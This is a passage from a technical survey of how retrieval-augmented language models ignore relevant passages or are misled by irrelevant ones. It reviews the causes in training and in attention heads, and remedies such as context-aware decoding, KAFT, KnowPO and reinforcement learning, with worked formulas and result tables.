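Training only on relevant passages is a clearer cause of overinclusion. The answer is in every training passage, so the model can always succeed by picking a plausible phrase and never has to check whether the passage answers the question. Given the 1968 passage, a model with this habit would pick "Hubert Humphrey". Li and colleagues found that this training made models follow relevant passages more often than noisy fine-tuning did, but caused the largest loss of robustness.

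Training a model with useful passages may also weaken the knowledge it stores. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and health. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the question's subject. Models trained with more documents from the right subject did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when the test documents were misleading or absent.

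Under the fallback rule, a model should follow a passage that gives a false answer, so the loss with misleading documents isn't overinclusion. The loss with no documents is more informative because it suggests that the models had less knowledge to fall back on. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a longer context never raises the minimum amount of information a model must store to reach a given error rate, because the model could always use just the shorter part. A model could therefore store less, but the proof doesn't show that training will make it do so.

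Fine-tuning on clean data can still teach a model to ignore its context if the model can already answer most of the questions from memory (second row of the table of cases). *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites Goyal and colleagues' finding that such fine-tuning makes a model rely more on memory.

General instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, can have a similar effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes this to the instruction data, because few examples in the three datasets it examined depend on text the user supplies. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families and finds that the tuned ones more often reject a short false statement and answer from memory. It describes this scepticism as specific to brief, unsupported claims. Hagström and colleagues' results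 on the CUB benchmark fit that description. Among Qwen2.5 models, instruction tuning correlated with following conflicting context less often when the context was a single CounterFact sentence (−0.36), but there was almost no correlation when it was a Wikipedia paragraph from Natural Questions (0.05).

Instruction tuning can reduce the harm from irrelevant text. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put true but irrelevant statements before questions, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. The accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7%, while that of the instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%.

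To check for this cause, a tester with access to the fine-tuning data can read a random sample of perhaps 200 examples and look for:

- target answers that don't follow from the passage, which encourage ignorance;
- answers the model already knew before fine-tuning, which also encourage ignorance;
- a complete lack of irrelevant passages, which encourages overinclusion.

Without the fine-tuning data, the tester can compare the model with its version from before fine-tuning, using questions that both answer the same way from memory. If contextual ignorance is higher after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning is the likely cause, although the comparison won't identify the harmful examples. The most convincing test is to repeat the fine-tuning on a cleaned copy of the data, as Li and colleagues did. None of this is possible for a closed model whose earlier versions and data are unavailable.

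### Strength of the memory answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*. It turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Suppose, in a much simplified model, that an irrelevant passage adds 3 to the logit of a wrong name and a relevant passage adds 6 to the logit of its answer. Whether the model changes its reply then depends on how far the memory answer was ahead:

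| Lead of the memory answer | With the irrelevant passage | With the relevant, conflicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | overinclusion | right |
| 5 | right | right |
| 8 | right | contextual ignorance |

A weak memory answer gives way too easily, while a strong one can survive even a passage that should replace it.

The CUB correlations given earlier support the first half of this better than the second. Models given irrelevant contexts kept their memory answers more often when those answers were stronger, on both Natural Questions (0.37) and CounterFact (0.35). But stronger memory answers were associated with following conflicting contexts less often only on CounterFact (−0.44). On DRUID, they were associated with following conflicting contexts more often (0.26), though many of those contexts call for the answer "None".

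Hagström and colleagues suggest that CounterFact's single sentences contain too little information to overcome a strong memory. The correlations combine results from different models, so they may partly reflect differences between models rather than between questions.

Zhang and colleagues' result on RGB, that more probable memory answers gave way to conflicting passages less often, comes from a single model, Baichuan2-7B. They measured the strength of a memory answer as its average log probability,

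$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the answer's tokens and $q$ is the question without passages. Averaging stops long answers from looking weak merely because they have more tokens. They then grouped the questions by strength and calculated adherence for each group. After *KnowPO*'s training the trend was much weaker, so training can change how readily a model gives up a strong memory answer.

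Model size is a poor substitute for measuring strength. Li and colleagues tested T5 models and PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, and found that larger models were more likely to ignore altered passages. But among the Qwen2.5 models in CUB, size had almost no correlation with following conflicting contexts (−0.01 on CounterFact and 0.09 on Natural Questions).

The check is to sort the test questions into three or more bands by memory strength and calculate both error rates in each band. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer from memory can measure strength instead. Strong memory is a likely cause of ignorance if the ignorance rate rises with each stronger band, and weak memory is a likely cause of overinclusion if the overinclusion rate falls.

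If a model ignores altered passages more often when they concern famous facts, the cause could be the passages rather than the model's memory, because a false claim about a famous fact may look less plausible. To test this, the tester can keep the question and replace a one-sentence conflict with a full, coherent passage that gives the same answer. If the model stops ignoring the context, the short passage was at least part of the cause.

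### How copied words affect the answer

The simplified model left out how a passage changes the logits. A language model updates a vector at each token's position in every layer, then computes the next token's logits from the final vector at the last position. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head gives the current and earlier positions weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's vector. *Feed-forward layers* work on one position at a time and add related information, such as facts about Germany at the word "Germany". Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

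Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token's logit rises if the token has appeared in the context, whether or not it is relevant, an effect they call *contextual entrainment*. For example, the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of" normally leads to "Europe", but adding "Japan is in Asia" or just "Asia" before it makes "Asia" more probable. Randomly chosen words such as "Promotion" also became more probable when they appeared in the context. This happened in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

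Entrainment usually raises a token's probability too little to change the answer. The affected tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and entrainment multiplied these by 10 to 100, so even the top of the range is about 10%. Entrainment should therefore cause overinclusion mainly when the answer from the model's memory has only a small lead.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a switch to every head in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to increase the right answer's lead over the distracting token while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads. Turning these off lowered the distracting token's average rank among all possible next tokens from about 38th to about 1,290th, compared with about 1,757th when there was no context. But the right token ranked first on average even with the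 heads on, so this test showed that turning them off made the model favour the distracting token less, not that it reduced the number of wrong answers.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of question and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Later work qualifies that conclusion. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for such heads using 19 kinds of relation. Switching off 80 heads found from a mixture of relations worked about as well as switching off 80 found for the relation being tested. Liu and Chu found that switching off 2–4% of heads, shared across relations, roughly halved entrainment. It also raised average accuracy across six models from 60.7% to 64.5% when the prompt contained an irrelevant statement. A tester may therefore not need a separate search for every type of question.

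### The Intrusion Pathway

Entrainment doesn't explain why irrelevant text can lower the right answer's own logit. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, give the example of putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Copying the word "Computers" would make "Berlin" less probable through competition, but wouldn't necessarily reduce its logit. They traced the effect in five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters:

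1. The stored knowledge remains available. The feed-forward layers add information related to Germany at the word "Germany", and the irrelevant sentence leaves the measured signal almost unchanged. They also add information related to computers at the word "Computers".

2. Some heads copy the irrelevant words to the last position. When the researchers replaced what a head read at one word and kept its attention weights fixed, the head's output shifted towards the replacement word.

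3. Heads in the middle layers that normally read an answer from the context mostly skip the irrelevant text. They gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention on average, compared with 19–27% for an answer in a matching sentence. But they also attended strongly to a name of the right type in a sentence about something else, such as "Madrid" outside a statement about capitals.

4. In other heads, mostly in later layers, attention to the irrelevant text coincides with weaker support for the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues call these *intrusion heads*.

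Step 3 suggests why a hard irrelevant passage is so likely to mislead the model. "Hubert Humphrey" is the right type of answer, so the heads that look up answers may attend to the name even though the sentence containing it doesn't answer the question. The study didn't test the election example, however.

To find the intrusion heads, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head $h$ a score:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \max\left(0,\ g_i^{\text{without}} - g_i^{\text{with}}\right)$$

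Here $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention from the last position to the irrelevant text in example $i$, and $g_i$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured with or without that text. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to that logit when the text is present.

They then split each head's output into the part it took from the irrelevant text and the part it took from everywhere else. The irrelevant text increased the model's support for words in that text but barely reduced its support for "Berlin" directly. Support for "Berlin" fell mostly because the heads contributed less from the question and the last position. The model still has the information about Germany, but these heads use it less.

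This effect varies with the model and the irrelevant text. In Llama-3.1-8B, short irrelevant statements lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competing answer fell by only 0.28 because the competing answers' logits fell too. Longer irrelevant paragraphs reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short statements raised both the logit and the lead. A fall in the right answer's logit is therefore weak evidence unless its lead also falls.

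### The masking test

Undoing the damage without losing the benefit of good passages was hard. Kukreja and colleagues first replaced the outputs of all the heads in the middle third of the network with those from a run without context. In four of the five models, this restored 41–90% of the lost logit but also removed 45–87% of the benefit those models got from a passage containing the answer.

They then tried a narrower change. In each model they chose about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that also read answers from useful passages. They blocked the attention of the chosen heads from the last position to the context. A head's attention weights must still add up to 1, so the blocked attention moves elsewhere. If $P$ is the part of a head's output that comes from the context, $U$ is the rest and $a$ is the share of attention on the context, masking changes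 the output by

$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}U$$

With 20% of its attention on the context, a head loses what it read there and its remaining output grows by a quarter.

The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, and then tested the mask on four other tasks with four models. Distracting text lowers accuracy, and *recovery* is the share of that loss that the mask reverses. For example, eight extra paragraphs lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 18%. The mask raised it to 47%, which recovered 29 of the 50 lost points, or 58%.

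| Task | Distracting text | Recovery with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | irrelevant quantities in maths problems | 57.3% |
| GSM-IC | an irrelevant sentence in a maths problem | 58.5% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs that don't support the answer | 48.5% |
| PubMedQA | irrelevant medical abstracts | 63.3% |
| Average | | 56.9% |

For comparison, they also replaced the whole vector at the last position, in one layer, with the vector from a run without the distracting text. This recovered 97.6% on average, so most of the damage is reversible at that position. It isn't a practical fix because it needs a second run with the distracting text already removed.

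The 57% is an average of very uneven results. With four extra HotpotQA paragraphs instead of eight, the mask left Llama's accuracy unchanged and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 50% to 46%. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives a recovery of 45.3% for PubMedQA, which would bring the average down to about 52%. The average also excludes cases where the added text did no harm, including one where the mask lowered Pythia's accuracy by nine points.

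RAG adds a further difficulty because retrieval usually returns useful and irrelevant passages together. In a separate test with both kinds in one prompt, masking a larger set of 20 intrusion heads made the right answer less probable in three of the five models. The mask covered the whole context, so it applied to relevant passages as well as irrelevant ones.

The four tasks measure only accuracy, so they don't show how much of the recovered loss was overinclusion. Copied words could lead the model to give a wrong name from a passage. Weaker support for the right answer could also lead it to give an answer found in neither the passages nor its memory, which belongs under "something else".

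The study provides less evidence about contextual ignorance. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking the heads that read answers from useful passages lowered the right answer's logit by 0.49, while blocking the intrusion heads lowered it by 0.06. If the heads that read answers contribute too little when the context conflicts with memory, the model might ignore a relevant passage, but the experiment didn't test such conflicts.

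### Entrainment heads and intrusion heads

The two sets of heads seem to differ, although both kinds promote words from the context:

| | Entrainment heads | Intrusion heads |
|---|---|---|
| Method of selection | trained switches that favour the right answer over the distracting token | attention to irrelevant text combined with weaker support for the right answer |
| Number compared in Llama-3.1-8B | 36, for capital cities | the 20 highest-scoring |
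| Heads in the last third of the layers | 3 of 36 | 17 of 20 |

Kukreja and colleagues point out that none of the 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads. That is weak evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time. The difference in depth is more convincing. Kukreja and colleagues also compared the intrusion heads only with the entrainment heads for capital cities. Comparing them with heads that cause entrainment across many relations, like those Zheng and Shi found, would be a better test.

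A tester with access to a model's internals can look for both mechanisms:

1. Take questions where an irrelevant passage changed the answer. Record the logits of the memory answer, the wrong answer and a few other plausible answers, with and without the passage, at the point where the reply begins.
2. See which logits moved. If the wrong answer rose while the others stayed about the same, copying is the likely cause. If the memory answer fell compared with the other plausible answers, its support weakened.
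3. Mask the suspected heads and run the questions again. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, since any interference with the network can change some answers.
4. Repeat the test with relevant passages, to find out whether the mask also stops the model from using them.

With a closed model, the tester can put the suspected name alone before the question, without the rest of the passage. If "Hubert Humphrey" alone changes the reply, the model may be reacting to the name rather than to the passage's information about 1968. This test can't identify the attention heads involved or show whether support for the memory answer weakened.

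### What small models don't show about larger ones

Most of the evidence about internal computation comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the effects of model size are mixed. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Entrainment is the rise in a token's logit when that token appears in the context. The larger models were better at resisting false statements but worse at ignoring random words. A false statement about the question raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest.

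The study treats resistance to false statements as an improvement. But under the fallback rule, a model that rejects "The capital of Germany is Munich" and answers "Berlin" shows contextual ignorance. Greater resistance could therefore mean both fewer factual mistakes and more contextual ignorance.

Liu and Chu tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and measured how likely they were to repeat a whole sentence from the context. This probability mostly fell as model size increased, while the context's influence on other, related sentences grew. Neither study shows what happens to the rate of overinclusion in much larger models.

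*The Intrusion Pathway* tests three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, but only by replacing the whole vector at the last position. On maths problems with an irrelevant sentence, the replacement raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 40.8% to 65.6%. So the damage was reversible in that model too, but the result doesn't show whether a small group of heads caused it or whether masking ten of them would help.

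Even in models of the same size, the heads to mask can change with training. Kukreja and colleagues ranked the heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only six of the ten heads to mask were the same in both versions. A tester should therefore select the heads again for each version of a model. The experiments also didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

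## Reduce the errors

Most remedies reduce one error but increase the other. Methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged are especially prone to this, because they make the model rely more on the retrieved passages or more on its memory without making it much better at telling which passages answer the question. Fine-tuning can reduce both error rates, but it takes more resources and has its own side effects.

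| Remedy, roughly from cheapest to most expensive | What it requires | Error it reduces | Effect on the other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to follow its passages | a new prompt | ignorance | overinclusion usually rises |
| Reject answers that no passage supports | a second answer and a small checking model | overinclusion | ignorance rises |
| Contrast predictions with and without passages | a second prediction for every token, and access to logits | ignorance | overinclusion often rises |
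| Fine-tune on relevant and irrelevant passages | training examples and access to parameters | both | depends on the mix |
| Train on pairs of good and bad answers | the same, plus bad answers | both | depends on the ratio of pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | many sampled answers to each question | depends on what earns the reward | ignorance can rise |

### Change the prompt

An "opinion-based" prompt asks the model what a narrator says instead of what is true. The election question would become "According to the narrator, who was the Democratic candidate?" Zhang and colleagues used this approach as a baseline for *KnowPO*. On their SQuAD 2.0 test, it raised Baichuan2-7B's adherence from 43.5% to 53.7% but lowered its noise robustness from 9.8% to 8.6%. On RGB, adherence rose from 65.0% to 79.5% and robustness fell from 24.0% to 19.5%.

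The same prompt doesn't always produce this trade. On KNOT, a set of questions that require reasoning from conflicting facts, it improved both of Baichuan2-7B's rates but lowered Llama-2-13B's adherence from 49.7% to 41.1%.

Worked examples in the prompt can also lower accuracy. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B prompts whose examples each included the top search result. When the model then answered new questions with retrieved passages, its accuracy was on average more than two points lower than when the examples had no passages. Examples in which the passage always helps probably teach the model to use whatever it receives, the same fault Li and colleagues found in training on relevant passages alone.

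A more elaborate prompting method, Astute RAG, has the model write down what it remembers, group that with the passages that agree with it, and resolve disagreements with each claim labeled by source. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reports that the source labels raised Astute RAG's accuracy by 0.6 points overall, raising it by 2.1 on Natural Questions but lowering it by 0.7 on TriviaQA. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested the method on Chinese pharmacy exam questions with irrelevant passages. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 62.2% with an ordinary prompt to 56.7% with Astute RAG, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose by a point.

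### Reject answers that the passages don't support

An entailment model can check an answer after the main model has written it. Yoran and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. The language model answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without.
2. A small entailment model (407 million parameters) judges whether the passage implies the question together with the answer that used it.
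3. If the entailment model gives at least a 50% probability that it does, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the memory answer.

This enforces the fallback rule from outside the model, so it also works with a closed model. A developer can enforce the context-only rule instead by having the system abstain at the last step.

One of their questions is who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B correctly named Steve Burton from memory, but answered incorrectly when the search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper. The passage doesn't say who plays Jason, so the filter should reject any answer based on it and restore "Steve Burton".

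Across five datasets, random passages lowered the accuracy of the prompted model by more than 10 points on average, and the filter prevented most of that loss. With the top Google result, accuracy with the filter never fell below accuracy without retrieval. But the filter also removed part of the gain on datasets where retrieval helped. Yoran and colleagues read up to 25 cases per dataset in which the filter had given a low score to a passage that led the model to the right answer. In about half of them, the passage implied the answer and the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the passage didn't imply the answer, and the model had probably combined it with its own knowledge.

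If the memory answer is wrong, the filter causes contextual ignorance whenever it rejects a useful passage. It can also turn one error into the other. Suppose the model reads the passage naming Harris and answers "Mark Kelly". The filter rightly rejects this answer, but the system then returns "Joe Biden". A better design for this case would first have the model try again with the same passage.

### Contrast predictions with and without the passages

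Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, works on each token as the model writes. The model predicts the next token twice, with the context $c$ and without it, and the method exaggerates the difference:

$$P(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\ell(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, $\ell$ is a token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. A larger $\alpha$ favours tokens that the context made more likely.

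The election example shows what this does to both errors. The logits below are invented, and each name counts as one token.

| Passage | Candidate | Logit with the passage | Logit without it | Adjusted logit, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming Harris | Biden | 6 | 7 | $2 \times 6 - 7 = 5$ |
| Naming Harris | Harris | 5 | 3 | $2 \times 5 - 3 = 7$ |
| About 1968 | Biden | 6 | 7 | $2 \times 6 - 7 = 5$ |
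| About 1968 | Humphrey | 4 | 2 | $2 \times 4 - 2 = 6$ |

Ordinary decoding picks "Biden" with both passages, which is wrong for the first (contextual ignorance) and right for the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the model correctly picks "Harris" with the first passage but wrongly picks "Humphrey" with the second, which is contextual overinclusion. Any $\alpha$ between 1/3 and 2/3 would get both right. A more distracting passage could leave no $\alpha$ that works for both, because the formula raises the score of any word that the passage makes more likely, even if the passage doesn't answer the question.

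Shi and colleagues note that a passage that doesn't influence the original predictions wouldn't influence the adjusted predictions either. But few irrelevant passages have no influence, because mentioning a word tends to raise its logit, as Niu and colleagues found.

The method works well on the problem it was designed for. On Natural Questions passages with the answer swapped for a random name, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with $\alpha = 1$. The gain was smaller, from 73.0% to 77.1%, for FLAN-T5 11B, which already followed its passages well. Its score on the unaltered passages fell by three points. These tests contained no irrelevant contexts, so they couldn't show a rise in overinclusion.

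In *Parenting*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both. For LLaMA2-7B, adherence rose only from 44.2% to 45.7%, while robustness fell from 16.4% to 8.8%. For Qwen1.5-14B, adherence rose from 59.7% to 65.0% and robustness fell from 21.4% to 17.2%. Like Li and colleagues, they count a reply as robust if it doesn't take its answer from an irrelevant passage, so abstentions don't explain the decline. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the method made both rates worse for Baichuan2-7B.

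Huang describes a variant that can abstain. It runs three prompts, one with only the question, one with the context and one that calls for an abstention, and takes a weighted average of their logits:

$$\ell = a\,\ell_{\text{memory}} + b\,\ell_{\text{context}} + (1-a-b)\,\ell_{\text{abstain}}$$

When the model is confident in neither its memory nor the context, the abstention prompt gets most of the weight, which suits the mixed rule. The variant sets the weights by comparing the model's confidence with its confidence on prompts without content. A model can be confident in a misleading passage, so these weights don't solve the problem of judging relevance. The variant also needs more predictions per token than the original.

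### Fine-tune on a mix of contexts

Fine-tuning can teach the distinction that the formula lacks. In 2022, Li and colleagues published a recipe called *knowledge-aware fine-tuning* (KAFT), which sets a different target for each kind of context:

| Context | Target answer | Label after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | true answer | from context |
| Relevant, with an altered answer | altered answer | from context |
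| Irrelevant | original model's memory answer | irrelevant context |
| Empty | original model's memory answer | empty context |

The model learns to follow the context from the altered examples, because it can't produce the target answer from memory. Training on irrelevant contexts also teaches it to ignore passages that don't help answer the question. Models differ in what they answer from memory, so a developer has to build a new training set for each one.

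For PaLM 540B, adherence was 24 times as high as after noisy fine-tuning, which uses the true answer as the target whatever the passage contains. This factor is so large partly because the noisily fine-tuned model hardly ever followed an altered passage. Robustness was six times as high as after noisy fine-tuning and 1.6 times as high as in the original model.

Reducing the share of altered contexts in the training data mainly lowered adherence, and reducing the share of irrelevant contexts mainly lowered robustness. The altered contexts lowered robustness slightly but raised adherence much more. Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the false answers. Without passages, PaLM 540B gave the false answer to 0.6% of the training questions before fine-tuning and 0.7% afterwards. T5 XL had the largest rise, from 6.1% to 7.2%.

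Yoran and colleagues showed in 2023 that a much smaller training set can help. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 Natural Questions items and about 900 multi-step questions. They paired each question with the top search result, a low-ranked one or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. With random passages at test time, the model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval. With the top Google result, it answered 45.7% of Natural Questions items correctly, compared with 42.4% for the best prompted version of the much larger Llama-2-70B.

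Including irrelevant passages in the training mix helped most when retrieval failed completely. Compared with a model trained only on top results, the model trained on the mix scored 0.2 points higher on average when given top results, 0.4 higher with low-ranked results and 3.2 higher with random ones.

Unlike KAFT, this recipe uses the true answer as the target for every passage. Similar noisy fine-tuning led Li and colleagues' models to ignore their passages. Yoran and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping single-step questions that a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 couldn't answer from memory, but a 13-billion-parameter model may not have memorized all the remaining answers. They didn't test conflicting contexts, so they would not have detected any rise in contextual ignorance.

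The recipe also has a drawback for systems that should sometimes abstain, because it produced Ret-Robust, the model that never abstained in Sun and colleagues' test.

### KnowPO: train against both errors

Both recipes train the model only on good answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model also needs examples of the two errors, so that training can make them less likely. Their method, KnowPO, has two stages and uses 11,000 conflicting and 7,700 irrelevant contexts built from SQuAD 2.0.

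The first stage, instruction tuning, is ordinary fine-tuning on prompts paired with desired replies. As in KAFT, these replies follow the fallback rule.

The second stage uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. There are three kinds:

| Context | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Error in the rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | "Kamala Harris" | "Joe Biden" | contextual ignorance |
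| Conflicting | "Kamala Harris" | "Mark Kelly" | contextual overinclusion |
| Irrelevant | "Joe Biden" | "Hubert Humphrey" | contextual overinclusion |

The rejected reply in the first row is the memory answer. In the other two rows, it is a word GPT-4 picked from the context as a plausible but wrong answer.

The model then learns from the pairs by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues devised. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from the start of this stage. The standard loss is

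$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in the two probabilities affects the loss. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred reply has become since the stage began, and the second does the same for the rejected reply.

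At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training then raises the log probability of "Kamala Harris" by 2 and lowers that of "Mark Kelly" by 3, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. Further training widens the gap between the two log probabilities, which ordinary fine-tuning on "Kamala Harris" alone doesn't directly do.

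Two imbalances in the preference pairs can cause the model to learn the wrong preference. The first is length. If the preferred replies are usually longer, the model can lower its loss by writing longer replies, without learning anything about the passages. In KnowPO's original data, the answers from memory were wordy and the answers from conflicting contexts were short, so a model that learned to prefer longer replies also learned to prefer answers from memory. Zhang and colleagues rewrote all the replies in a standard format to make their average lengths about equal.

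The other imbalance is between pairs against ignorance and pairs against overinclusion in irrelevant contexts. These kinds of pairs have opposite effects on the two rates. Zhang and colleagues used them in a ratio of about 1:1. Above that ratio, extra pairs against ignorance improved adherence less and reduced robustness more.

On the SQuAD 2.0 test, the results were:

| Method | Baichuan2-7B, $R_{Ad}$ | Baichuan2-7B, $R_{Ro}$ | Llama-2-13B, $R_{Ad}$ | Llama-2-13B, $R_{Ro}$ |
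|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 9.8% | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| KAFT | 58.8% | 21.4% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Instruction tuning only | 71.1% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| Preference training only | 69.4% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 42.9% |
| KnowPO (both stages) | 80.6% | 38.8% | 76.1% | 44.6% |
| KnowPO without length matching | 54.5% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% |

Without length matching, KnowPO lost most of its gain in adherence. The unmatched models scored about five points higher on robustness, as expected of models that rely on memory.

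Even so, 61% of Baichuan2-7B's replies to irrelevant contexts differed from the answer it gave from memory. Zhang and colleagues don't break that figure down, so it is unknown how many of those replies show overinclusion.

The preference stage, which is the new part of the method, added 9.6 points to Baichuan2-7B's adherence but almost nothing to Llama-2-13B's. Instruction tuning on the same contexts accounts for most of the improvement in both models. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start with instruction tuning, since it doesn't require bad answers as training examples.

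Zhang and colleagues say that KnowPO outperforms earlier methods by over 37%. This figure is the relative gain in Baichuan2-7B's adherence over KAFT on this one test ($80.6/58.8 \approx 1.37$). The equivalent gain for Llama-2-13B is 16%.

The training also helped on medical questions, but it improved adherence more than robustness. On CMB, a Chinese medical dataset, Baichuan2-7B's adherence rose from 58.7% to 96.2%, while its robustness rose only from 10.7% to 24.1%. Testing how such a model handles irrelevant contexts is therefore especially important before using it outside its training domain.

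### Reward true answers

Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers and makes the better ones more likely. Knowledgeable-R1, the method that *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* proposes, uses this to teach a model when to override its passages. For each training question:

1. The model writes several answers without passages.
2. It writes several more with the passages.
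3. The training program scores the answers from both steps against the true answer. It then treats the answers from the first step as if they were also possible replies to the prompt with passages.

The third step matters because a model that leans on its passages would rarely produce its memory answer with the passages present, so ordinary reinforcement learning would seldom get the chance to reward it. Each reply $i$ in the combined pool receives an *advantage*:

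$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Suppose three of four memory answers are true but only one of four answers based on the passages is. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a true answer scores +1 and a false one −1. Training then makes the true memory answers more likely when the model sees those passages.

The method also multiplies the penalty for false memory answers by a factor that can fall to 0.01. On ConFiQA, a dataset with true and altered passages, the factor settled at that minimum within eight training steps. False memory answers then carry almost no penalty in this comparison, which favours memory.

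Qwen2.5-7B gave the true answer this often:

| Passages | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (ConFiQA, several facts) | 66.4% | 77.4% | 75.5% |
| False (ConFiQA, several facts) | 8.1% | 19.7% | 37.3% |
| Irrelevant (pharmacy exam) | 62.2% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Partly irrelevant (HotpotQA) | 20.4% | 27.9% | 31.5% |

The largest gain is on false passages, where the share of true answers rose from 19.8% to 79.6% on questions the model could answer from memory. This is a success for training that rewards truth, but a tester using the fallback rule would record most of those answers as contextual ignorance. This kind of training is suitable only for systems meant to resist misinformation, and would be a poor choice for a system that has to report what a client's documents say.

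A better test of whether a model wrongly ignores context is to give it a true passage that contradicts its false memory. On one ConFiQA set of this kind, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 69.1% and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 72.2%. On another, the scores were 73.1% and 72.0%. The side effect therefore seems small, though the paper's claim of no loss with accurate passages is slightly too strong. The paper also reports that giving more weight to context-based answers during training removes the loss on true passages and keeps most of the gain on false ones.

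The gain on irrelevant passages is less convincing. On the pharmacy questions Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly from memory, it scored 83.6% with an ordinary prompt and 83.2% after training. Its overall improvement must therefore have come from questions it had answered incorrectly from memory, so the results don't show that training helped it retain correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B did improve on the questions it had answered correctly from memory, from 68.0% to 78.1%.

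### Reward the use of the right evidence

A model rewarded only for its final answer gets the same reward whether it found the right passage or ignored all the passages and remembered the answer. Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, tried to fix this by adding a second reward for identifying the useful information. The model has to copy or paraphrase that information into a marked span while it reasons, and it gets the second reward if a judge model, GPT-OSS 20B, finds that the span matches a reference.

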